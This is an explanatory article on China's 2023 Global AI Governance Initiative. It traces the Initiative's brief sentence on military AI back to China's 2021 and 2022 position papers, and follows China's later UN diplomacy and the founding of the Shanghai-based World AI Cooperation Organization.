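# China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and its provisions on military AI

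## What is the Global AI Governance Initiative, and what does it ask of states?

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is a list of non-binding proposals on how countries should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. China issued it on 18 October 2023. The English text is about 900 words long and deals mostly with civilian matters such as data protection, risk testing and help for developing countries, with one sentence on the military use of AI.

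### Announcement and publication

President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade projects. Most of his speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), was about the programme, which was then ten years old. Xi listed eight steps that China would take to support it. The fifth, on science and technology, includes two sentences on AI, just after a promise to raise the number of joint laboratories to 100 within five years. Xi said that China "will put forward" the Initiative at the forum and was ready for more exchanges with other countries on the safe development of AI. He did not mention military AI. Vladimir Putin and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, were present, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's official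 account, *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the Third Belt and Road* (2023).

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and much of AI inside the country, published the full text on the day of the speech, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published it in English, as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on a page dated 20 October. At a meeting on technical standards in early November, Gao Lin, one of the regulator's directors, proposed a domestic use for the Initiative as a guiding framework for writing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

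Zhang Jun's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) conveyed the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked him to circulate it among the member states. The UN did so on 30 October, as General Assembly document A/78/565. Zhang did not ask the Assembly to vote on the Initiative or endorse it, so the document number shows only that the UN has it on file. He attached it to five agenda items, none of which has military AI as its title. They include information technology for development, information technology in international security, cybercrime and the ban on biological weapons.

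By October 2023, China had already launched three much broader "global initiatives", on development, security and civilization, which serve as headings for its foreign policy. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson presented the AI Initiative as part of advancing all three, but it has since remained slightly separate. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (August 2026), Sun Xiaobo, a senior ministry official, counted four major global initiatives and named the one on AI alongside them.

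### Chip controls and the Bletchley summit

The speech came one day after the United States tightened its limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, on 17 October, and the timing invites speculation about a link. The new rules added a second performance threshold to cover chips that designers had adapted to fall below the old one, and extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The United States openly justified the rules on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) argued that such chips help armed forces to plan, make decisions and jam enemy signals.

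Within hours, the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times compared the two events. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted Chinese openness with an American "blockade aimed at preserving its hegemony". Although people often associate the word "hegemony" with the Initiative, it appears in neither the Chinese nor the English text. It comes from a position paper on military AI that China issued in December 2021.

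Nothing in the public record shows that China wrote or timed the Initiative as a reply to the chip rules. Less than a day separated the two, which left very little time to draft and translate eleven proposals, and Global Times was already quoting the English version that afternoon. But the dispute over chips was older. Washington had imposed the first version of these controls in October 2022, and *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) identifies escape from such constraints, and from international isolation, as a practical goal of Chinese diplomacy on AI. The paper describes the policy as a whole and makes no claim about the week of the Initiative's release.

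The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain followed on 1 and 2 November. The British government had published the programme on 16 October, according to the law firm White & Case, so the summit was public knowledge when Xi spoke. It is unknown whether the summit influenced the date of the announcement. China's delegation promoted the Initiative there, as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported, and Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui referred to it in the opening session. China signed the summit's declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

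### The eleven proposals

The text opens with three general paragraphs. In the first, China describes AI as a source of both great opportunity and unpredictable risk, and its governance as a task for all countries. In the second, it asks states to give development and security equal weight. In the third, it calls for sharing information and working out "frameworks, norms and standards" based on broad consensus. The Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, introduces that call with "we reaffirm" where the English has "we call on". The Chinese wording more openly acknowledges that the ministry had made some of these points before.

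Eleven unnumbered proposals follow. The first is a statement of purpose: AI should serve human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change.

The Global AI Governance Initiative says that those who supply AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese text, but not the English, adds that they should accept that country's legal jurisdiction, which is the most concrete demand in the passage for a company selling abroad. China also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The last phrase covers much more than election meddling. A government could invoke it against a foreign chatbot whose answers it found politically unwelcome.

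The Initiative addresses military AI in one 25-word sentence at the end of its third proposal. The proposal first sets out the principle of "AI for good", respect for international law and a list of common human values, then calls on states to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Finally, China asks "all countries, especially major countries" to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and applying AI in the military field.

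The fourth proposal is the sharpest part of the document. Under it, every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have the same right to develop and use AI. China asks for shared knowledge and open-source technology. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The proposal names no country, though in October 2023 the United States was the obvious candidate. The Chinese text adds the word "maliciously" both to the obstruction of other countries and to the cutting of supply chains. This makes the Chinese version harsher as an accusation but narrower as a rule, because a state could answer that its controls had an honest security purpose.

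The fifth proposal is the closest the Initiative comes to technical regulation. In it, China calls for a system that tests AI and sorts it by level of risk, with different rules for different levels. China also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, keep them under human control, and build them so that others can review and trace what they do. "Human control" is a central phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, but here the duty falls on "R&D entities" in a passage about trustworthy technology in general, and nothing in the wording ties it to the sentence on military AI two proposals earlier.

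The sixth, seventh and eighth proposals, on data and ethics, cover privacy and the illegal collection of personal information; bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender; and ethical review with clear lines of responsibility. The tenth encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks.

The ninth and eleventh proposals concern how countries should make decisions about AI together. China favours wide participation, consensus and gradual steps, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It wants developing countries to have a stronger voice and to receive help building their own capacity. In the closing sentence, China supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI.

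In a Times of London article reprinted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023), the ambassador groups the first four of these proposals under development, the next three under security and the last four under governance. This places the sentence on military AI under development, while "security" covers testing, data protection and non-discrimination. The grouping may simply follow the order of the text, but it gives little sign that the drafters thought of the Initiative as an arms control document.

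The ministry's own summary points the same way. On the day of the speech China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) named five "core components":

- a people-centred approach and AI for good;
- equality among countries, with no exclusive groups;
- testing by level of risk;
- governance frameworks built on broad consensus, with UN talks on an institution;
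- help for developing countries.

None of them concerns the military. The spokesperson took the phrase about AI for good from the third proposal but omitted its closing sentence on armed forces. The spokesperson also left out the passages on sovereignty and supply chains. Omitting supply chains fits poorly with the idea that the Initiative was an answer to the chip rules, since a ministry with that purpose would presumably have led with its complaint about coercive measures.

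### Legal status

The Initiative is a unilateral proposal with no signatories and no procedure for other states to join. It does not define its terms, so each government can decide for itself which countries are "major" and what counts as prudent. It sets no deadlines, reporting duties or means of verification. Its provisions are worded as recommendations, with "should" nearly throughout and "must" only once, at the start of the third proposal. That "must" is an accident of translation, because the Chinese text uses the same word there (应, "should") as in the proposals before and after it.

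In practice, no government could prove that China or any other state had violated the Initiative's sentence on military AI. A state that wanted to comply could not learn from the sentence what to do differently. Other governments can, however, quote it back to Beijing as a public commitment by China.

### The department and the two forums

The Initiative falls under the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control. The department lists it among its positions in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, alongside a 2022 paper on AI ethics and a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI. According to the ministry, the department handles disarmament, non-proliferation and export control, organises treaty negotiations and guides Chinese missions abroad on these subjects. It also speaks for China on military AI. Its director general, Sun Xiaobo, is now also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs.

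Much of its work on military AI takes place in two forums. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. Its members meet in Geneva. In 2013 they agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

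The other forum is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York, which debates disarmament and international security (United Nations, *Report of the First Committee*, 2025). Sun led the Chinese delegation there on 5 October 2023, less than two weeks before Xi's speech, and warned of states pursuing "absolute military superiority", as Minlu Zhang (2023) reported in China Daily. All UN members sit on the committee. It can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block them, but they are not legally binding.

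## What does the Initiative say about military AI, and how much of it was new?

In the Initiative's sentence on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that "all countries, especially major countries, should adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" toward "the research, development, and application of AI technologies in the military field". None of this was new in October 2023, as China had proposed all of it, and a good deal more, in December 2021.

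### The wording of the sentence

The sentence addresses only governments. "Major countries" translates 大国, which can also mean "great powers", and many readers will take it as a reference to the United States. But China also counts itself among the major countries, the group from which it expects the most. Its diplomats regularly call it a "responsible major country", as Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, did before the Security Council in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

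The scope is very wide. "The military field" includes logistics, intelligence and command as well as weapons, whereas the CCW talks in Geneva concern only lethal autonomous weapons. The sentence also covers every stage from research to use in battle. It does not mention selling or passing military AI to others, a risk that China had raised in 2021.

The Initiative does not define "prudent and responsible", but China had used the phrase before. In the 2021 position paper, it opened a sentence in which China also asked states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. The Initiative keeps only the opening. In April 2025, China used the phrase as a heading in a UN submission and again covered absolute military advantage, miscalculation and an arms race under it. The ministry has therefore mostly meant restraint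 between rival powers when calling for prudence. Someone who knew only the Initiative would more likely think of careful testing or the protection of civilians, which the ministry had dealt with under other headings.

The English wording also changed slightly, from a prudent "manner" in 2021 to a prudent "attitude" in 2023. Other states can observe a manner of acting more easily than an attitude, but the change may only reflect a translator's choice, so it is weak evidence of a shift in China's position.

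### The two earlier papers

China submitted the position paper to a CCW review conference on 13 December 2021. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, called it the country's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind in that forum. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation, and includes some fairly specific requests. China asked states to train the people who operate AI weapons, restrict the military use of AI data, and ensure that a human can suspend a weapon at any time.

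The Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) deals mainly with civilian AI, but China submitted it to the same weapons forum. Wang (2022), in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*, reported that China presented it to a meeting of the CCW's member states on 16 November 2022. The position paper refers to the 2021 paper and its request that states observe ethical norms. Its own recommendations cover regulation, research, use and international cooperation, but do not mention weapons.

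The table compares the three documents in their English versions, except where it names the Chinese text.

| Subject | 2021 position paper | 2022 ethics paper | The Initiative (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudence in military AI | "Prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "Prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Absolute military advantage | States should not seek it | Nothing | Nothing |
| War and hegemony | Military AI must not serve either | Nothing | Nothing |
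| Technological advantages | China opposes using them against other states' sovereignty and territorial security | Nothing | Similar objection on sovereignty, in the Chinese text only |
| AI for good | A principle for weapon systems | A general principle | A general principle |
| International law | International humanitarian law, by name | Laws in general | "Relevant international laws" |
| Human control | Covers weapon systems, with suspension at any time | A duty on developers | A duty on developers |
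| Responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility | Clear responsibilities for AI-related entities | Nearly the same as 2022 |
| Regulation by tier and category | For military AI | For AI in general | For AI in general |
| Premature use of risky technology | States should avoid it | Developers should avoid it | Nothing |
| Technology blocs | No "ideological lines", no overstretching of national security | No exclusive groups or "malicious obstruction" | No "ideological lines" or exclusive groups |
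| Ethics | States should observe national or regional norms | Detailed recommendations | Condensed from 2022, partly near word for word |

Of the Initiative's proposals, the eighth borrows most closely from the 2022 ethics paper. In that paper, China asks governments to "clarify responsibilities and power boundaries", to respect the legitimate rights of all groups, and to respond promptly to ethical concerns at home and abroad. The eighth proposal makes the same three requests in the same order, with a few words replaced by synonyms. It also takes from the paper the idea of "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators can adjust quickly as the technology changes.

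The Initiative takes its framing from the 2021 paper on military AI. Both documents begin with the opportunities and unpredictable risks of AI, move on to a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" idea of security, and then welcome contributions from governments, companies and research institutes. This shared order suggests that the Initiative was adapted from the military paper, with the subject widened to AI in general. The shared wording is weaker evidence, because several of the phrases are stock phrases of Chinese diplomacy.

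The Initiative took some phrases that China had used to warn about armies and applied them to non-state groups. In 2021 China asked states to prevent the "misuse and malicious use" of weapon systems and the indiscriminate harm that could follow. The Initiative uses the same terms for terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, whom every government already opposes.

The provision on human control changed in a similar way. The 2021 position paper made human control a requirement for weapons. The 2022 ethics paper called on governments to demand it of "R&D entities", the organisations that research and develop AI, and the Initiative follows the 2022 version. A weapons laboratory is also an R&D entity, so a government could read the duty as covering military research, but it would still apply only to the people who build a system, not to the commander who later uses it in combat.

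The Initiative's largest legal omission is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. China replaced the name with "relevant international laws" (in Chinese, "applicable international law"). The general term includes humanitarian law wherever that law applies, so no state gained a legal exemption. But the specific name would have pointed readers to existing rules on targeting and civilian harm, and the Initiative's sentence on military AI does not mention any rules.

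Most of what the Initiative adds to the two papers is civilian, covering open-source technology, disinformation, supply chains and climate change. China also dropped its 2021 objection to "overstretching the notion of national security", which would have applied to the dispute over chips, since Beijing tends to describe American export controls that way.

### Hegemony and "advantages in AI technology"

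In the section on military policies in its 2021 position paper, China wrote that no one should use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation, quoted the line the week the paper came out. Li Song, speaking for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in Geneva, used the Chinese term 谋求霸权 ("seek hegemony"). He also urged states to show restraint in developing AI weapons, a plainer request than a call for prudence.

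The Initiative has no such line in either language. The closest passages object to interference in other states and to "technological monopolies", and Chinese commentators might well describe both as hegemony. But neither passage limits what a state may do with its armed forces. The first is in a proposal on AI products, services and disinformation, and the second is in one on equal access to technology.

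The Chinese text of the passage on interference is closer to the 2021 paper than the English text is. In Chinese, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objects to exploiting *advantages* in AI technology (技术优势) to manipulate opinion, meddle in other countries' affairs or harm their sovereignty. The English version has only "using AI technologies". It therefore applies to anyone who uses AI to spread disinformation, however modest their technology, while the Chinese version is aimed at whoever has the lead, which most readers in 2023 would have taken to mean the United States.

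The word also links the passage to the military paper of 2021, in which China opposed the use of "advantages in AI technology" against the "sovereignty and territorial security" of other states. The Chinese text of the Initiative mentions advantages and sovereignty but omits territorial security, the part that most clearly concerned armed force. The English version also omits advantages, so its readers have little reason to suspect a connection.

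The omission was in China's own official English translation and was not introduced by UN translators. The UN marked the version that Zhang sent to the Secretary-General as "Original: English", and its wording on this point is identical to the Foreign Ministry's. The omission was probably an accident of translation and not a change of policy, since Chinese officials have continued to make the same objection in English. In his November 2026 speech, Fu opposed "using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states", as Xinhua reported.

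### Later statements

Six weeks after Xi's speech, on 30 November 2023, a journalist asked China's Ministry of National Defence about reports that Beijing and Washington might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. Senior Colonel Wu Qian, the ministry's spokesman, mentioned the Initiative first, then the position papers on military AI and on ethics. He repeated the Initiative's sentence on military AI and went further. Jiang (2023), in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*, reported that Wu opposed using AI advantages to undermine other countries' sovereignty and called for "absolute human control" over weapon systems.

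The Chinese transcript in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* differs from the English in two places. In the Chinese, Wu spoke of sovereignty "and territorial security", the phrase missing from the Initiative. He also said that weapons should *always* remain under human control, which concerns time, whereas "absolute" suggests a degree of control that he did not promise. Wu did not bring back the references to hegemony, absolute military advantage or international humanitarian law.

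China returned to those three points in April 2025, in a paper it submitted under a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The paper, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), cites the 2021 position paper and the Initiative one after the other, as parts of a single policy. It asks states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, to comply with international humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties, and to keep weapons under human control, with humans as "the final subject of responsibility".

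The line on hegemony also reappears, reworded. China now wanted to ensure that AI does not become a tool for "launching an invasion and pursuing hegemony", where the 2021 line had referred to starting a war. The Chinese version, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, has "invading other countries" (侵略他国). The new wording is narrower, because a government can start a war and deny that it has invaded anyone, for example by calling the war self-defence or an internal matter.

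China's 2025 submission in turn borrowed from the Initiative, applying its proposal on risk testing to military AI almost word for word. The Initiative therefore did add something to China's position on military AI, though the addition came eighteen months later and from a passage about civilian AI.

Chinese diplomats have since repeated the points that the Initiative omitted, in varying selections:

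- In a working paper for the CCW in November 2025, China (2025) again cited both earlier position papers and named international humanitarian law.
- In June 2026 Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).
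- In September 2026 Fu Cong, speaking at the Security Council for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, restated the request for prudence. He added opposition to indiscriminate attacks and to deliberate attacks on civilians, and said that humans must always hold the final power of decision.

Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Arms Control Department, gave a fuller list in the First Committee on 8 October 2026. He named four principles, which China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) translates as human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He said humans "must remain the ultimate responsible actors". He also told states not to use AI to seek "absolute military superiority" and warned against an arms race.

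The third principle resembles the tiered regulation of 2021, and the fourth resembles the old preference for broad consensus. The list therefore has more in common with the 2021 position paper than with the sentence on military AI. Responsibility is the only idea from that sentence that appears as a heading in the list. Sun, who represented China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, did mention hegemony that day, but he was talking about world politics in general. In the Chinese account of his speech, he complained that "hegemonism" was damaging the post-war order, then accused the United States of pursuing absolute strategic advantage through its nuclear alliances.

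### Did China dilute its position or summarise it?

The Initiative can be read as a retreat. Xi announced it himself and China had the UN circulate it, so it carries more political weight than a paper from the disarmament ambassador, and foreign governments are more likely to know it. But China left out the points that were more demanding for an army. Lack of space is a weak explanation, since the drafters included biodiversity and could have named humanitarian law in half a line.

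The other reading is that China put a summary under Xi's name and left the detail to the Arms Control Department. On this reading, the military sentence refers to an existing position, and the "we reaffirm" in the Chinese text supports this. China is also unlikely to have wanted to abandon its position on human control, because its defence spokesman repeated it six weeks later, in an answer that began with the Initiative. In 2025, China also cited the 2021 paper to the UN as a current statement of its views.

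Knowing who wrote the Initiative would help settle the matter, but no public source names the drafters. Indirect evidence points to the Arms Control Department. The closest models for the text are two papers that China presented in a disarmament forum. The department had also used similar language in December 2021, when its deputy head, Ma Shengkun, recommended "intelligence for good" and stronger evaluation of AI as ways of regulating military uses, according to CNA.

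The 2021 position paper is missing from the web page where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the Initiative among the department's positions. China does not appear to have quietly withdrawn the paper, since it has cited it twice since the start of 2025. The department also has a separate heading for conventional arms control, where the paper, a submission to the CCW, would fit.

There is some evidence that the Cyberspace Administration was a second author of the Initiative. A Commerce Ministry website that reposted the English text credited the Administration's site as the source, although China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had also published the text. The credit is weak evidence of authorship, because it shows only where an editor copied the text. But the passages on personal data and risk testing fall within the Administration's field, and joint drafting could explain why so little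 of the text is about military matters.

The second reading fits the later record better. The Initiative, China's best-known document on AI, contains very little of its policy on military AI, but that policy did not become weaker in October 2023. It is harder to explain in this way why the Initiative omits China's 2021 request that states ensure humans can suspend an AI weapon at any time. The request is also missing from Wu's answer and the 2025 submission, and press accounts of Sun's speech do not mention it. Officials may consider it part of "human control", but it was among the few Chinese proposals that an engineer could test on an actual weapon, by checking whether the weapon stops on command.

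## What became of the call for governance through the United Nations?

Three years after the Initiative, the UN has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing it, but no institution with the power to govern it. China has meanwhile founded its own organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN. The organisation's founding agreement limits it to civilian AI.

### What China promised

In the last sentence of the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but it does not propose creating one. China gave the institution no name, powers, membership or budget, and did not say who should start the talks or when. A government could meet this commitment by attending talks, even if they never led to a decision.

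The phrase "within the United Nations framework" describes the talks and leaves open whether the institution itself would belong to the UN. The institution would "coordinate efforts" on major issues of AI development, security and governance, which sounds more like a forum for governments than an inspection body. "Security" could include armed forces, but China did not say so.

China's call for international governance of AI began with military uses. In its 2021 position paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked states to work together for "the joint regulation of military applications of AI" and for "a universal international regime". In diplomacy, a regime usually means a set of rules, with or without an organisation to run them. The paper's recommendations do not mention the UN.

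The next version came in February 2023, in the Chinese government's *Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which lists areas for cooperation under one of Xi's broader initiatives. In the fifteenth of the paper's twenty points, China offered to promote "an international mechanism with broad participation" for AI security, and cited its papers on military AI and on ethics. China again left out the UN. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because elsewhere in the list China wanted the UN as "central coordinator" against terrorism and the World Health Organization to lead on public health.

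Between 2021 and October 2023, China's call widened from military AI to AI in general, and it now referred to an institution, which is more concrete than a regime. But the wording of China's commitment became weaker. China had asked states to "work together" for the regime and offered to "promote" the mechanism, but it only supported discussions about the institution. The drafters may have chosen a more cautious verb because an institution linked to the UN would cost money and might one day make demands on China, though no public source confirms this.

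In its April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, China asked for an "open, fair and effective" mechanism for security governance. China was returning to the vaguer noun, "mechanism," in wording close to a phrase in the Initiative's preamble.

### The arguments over the UN

China's main argument for the UN is equal membership. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu made this argument in New York on 25 September 2025, at the launch of the UN's new forum on AI. He said that all countries are entitled to take part in decisions about AI and benefit from the results, and that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He called the UN the "main channel" for this work.

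On 23 September 2026, Fu Cong, speaking for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, told the Security Council that exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to choose sides hurt small and medium-sized states in particular. He added that they split technical standards and make systems incompatible, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security.

Chinese scholars make similar points. Li Yan (2026), in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, calls the UN the "most universal, representative, and authoritative platform" for AI governance. Xiao (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua University, argues in *China's vision for global AI governance*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN, that governance should not become an instrument of "technological containment". Xiao accepts that every country has legitimate security concerns but counts export controls on advanced chips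 among the barriers that create new digital divides.

Outside China, Qiao-Franco and van Beek attribute the same diplomacy to self-interest and fear. In their account, the chip controls and Washington's efforts to gather like-minded governments around "democratic values" strengthened Beijing's fear of containment. Beijing has also used multilateral forums to gain influence over rules that Western states had long dominated. They also describe China's preference for forums where governments have the central role. China is among the largest contributors to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, at roughly $6.6 million a year, and its delegates have consistently pushed to extend the agency's work to AI.

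Ma's speech fits this account. Under the heading of international law, he told states to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" and to prevent AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". The first is Beijing's usual complaint about export controls. But a developing country's claim to a vote does not depend on China's reasons for supporting it, even if those reasons are self-interested.

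Rules made through the UN may also be weak. Almost 200 governments rarely agree on anything strict, and the Initiative makes agreement harder by insisting on consensus and respect for national differences. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He criticizes the UN for "meaningless" discussions but does not accuse China of wanting weak rules. Li Yan, who is much friendlier to the UN, also admits that gradual, consensus-based governance lags behind the technology.

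Smaller groups have not obviously done better than the UN. The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI in September 2024, but according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it. People who worry about weak rules therefore have good reason to expect little from the UN, but not much reason to expect more from a smaller group.

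### Civilian AI at the UN

China's first success in the General Assembly after the Initiative was a resolution it proposed on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. Capacity-building here means training, equipment and expertise for developing countries with little AI of their own. China followed the resolution with an action plan in September 2024. Ma credited the plan with benefits in healthcare, farming, education and early warning of disasters, and did not mention military use.

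China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) turned much of the Initiative into a longer list of tasks. The World AI Conference in Shanghai published the plan's thirteen points on 26 July 2025. They range from shared data sets and energy standards to joint laboratories, and repeat the Initiative's proposal for testing and managing AI by level of risk. The plan neither covers military AI nor expressly excludes it. It contains no counterpart to the Initiative's request for prudence, and its paragraph on safety discusses data, testing and misuse in general terms.

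In the plan, China took the UN "as the main channel" and backed two bodies there, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both originated in the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly approved in September 2024, rather than in the Initiative. The Assembly settled their terms of reference in August 2025. The panel assesses the science, and governments discuss policy at the dialogue, which held its first session in July 2026.

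The Initiative put civilian and military AI in one document, but the UN has mostly handled them separately, and it deals with weapons outside the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly has passed separate resolutions on AI in the military field, which Magliveras distinguishes from the panel and the dialogue in his survey of the UN's work. Talks on autonomous weapons have also been held separately, and expanded from Geneva to New York during 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

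The panel and the dialogue are nevertheless useful to China. Xiao was struck by the panel's argument that the "AI divide" increasingly separates countries that can shape the technology from those that cannot, which is similar to Beijing's own argument. But neither body governs anything, so neither is the institution that China had wanted states to discuss.

China has said less about that institution since 2025. The Action Plan does not mention it. Ma spoke of "gradually building" a framework and a set of standards, and Fu asked in September 2026 for a widely accepted global framework soon, but the published accounts of their speeches contain no new call for talks on an institution. China has not formally dropped the idea. It submitted the Initiative again for a meeting of a UN commission in Geneva in November 2025, as the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority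 theme* (2025).

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The Action Plan came out of the same conference that day but does not mention the proposal.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered there. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania,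 signed on 30 and 31 July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 37.

According to Magliveras's analysis of the agreement, Article 3 expressly limits WAICO to the civilian domain. Within that domain, the organisation is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, align their strategies and technical standards, and support open-source development. It is also to promote global governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework".

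A member that wants to discuss drones or battlefield software must therefore do so elsewhere. Civilian and military AI will be hard to keep separate, because much AI has both kinds of use, as China itself pointed out in its 2021 position paper. An open-source vision model or a shared testing standard developed through WAICO could be used in a weapon, and the organisation would have no mandate to deal with the result.

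WAICO has a secretariat and a decision-making council. The council needs a quorum of two-thirds of the members and must try for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. This rule is more workable than the "consensus-based decision-making" that China recommended in the Initiative, and no single member, including China, can formally block a decision once enough others agree. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as it does not distort the organisation's purposes.

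The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which allows an early start, but Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members could become little more than a bilateral arrangement. Although membership is open to all, he thinks its promoters are looking mainly to Asia and Africa, and possibly Latin America, and are not much concerned with Western states.

### Does WAICO fit the Initiative's call?

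António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark is useful to Beijing because WAICO might seem to bypass the UN. But Xinhua is a state agency and quoted only those two words of the remark directly. Guterres also said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", which the UN already provides and WAICO also offers in principle.

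China asked for talks inside the UN and then created WAICO outside it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape the governance of technology "outside the United Nations system". Magliveras calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". On a strict reading, the Initiative permits an institution outside the UN, because its reference to the UN concerns the discussions. The way China created WAICO is harder to reconcile with the text, because China announced the plan at its own conference and invited other states to sign in Shanghai.

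China could answer that WAICO was never meant to be the institution mentioned in the Initiative's closing sentence. Most of WAICO's functions concern cooperation and trade in AI, and only a few come close to governing AI. This answer would remove the contradiction, but it would mean that the original call has produced nothing. It would also be awkward for China, which presents WAICO as a major step in global AI governance.

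Chinese officials have replied that WAICO and the UN complement each other. The foreign ministry says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Ma looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between it and the UN dialogue. At the Security Council in September 2026, Fu restated China's support for the UN as the main channel, then presented WAICO as an open platform that more countries were welcome to join.

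This is consistent, since a main channel allows for others. But the reference to the Charter proves little, because any group of states can say that it follows the Charter's purposes, and saying so gives the UN no authority over WAICO's budget, membership or decisions. The promise of convergence means more, but either organisation could influence the other. Magliveras cites A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who suggests that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. Magliveras considers this still unproven, but expects that the UN would find it hard to ignore WAICO if it produced binding rules.

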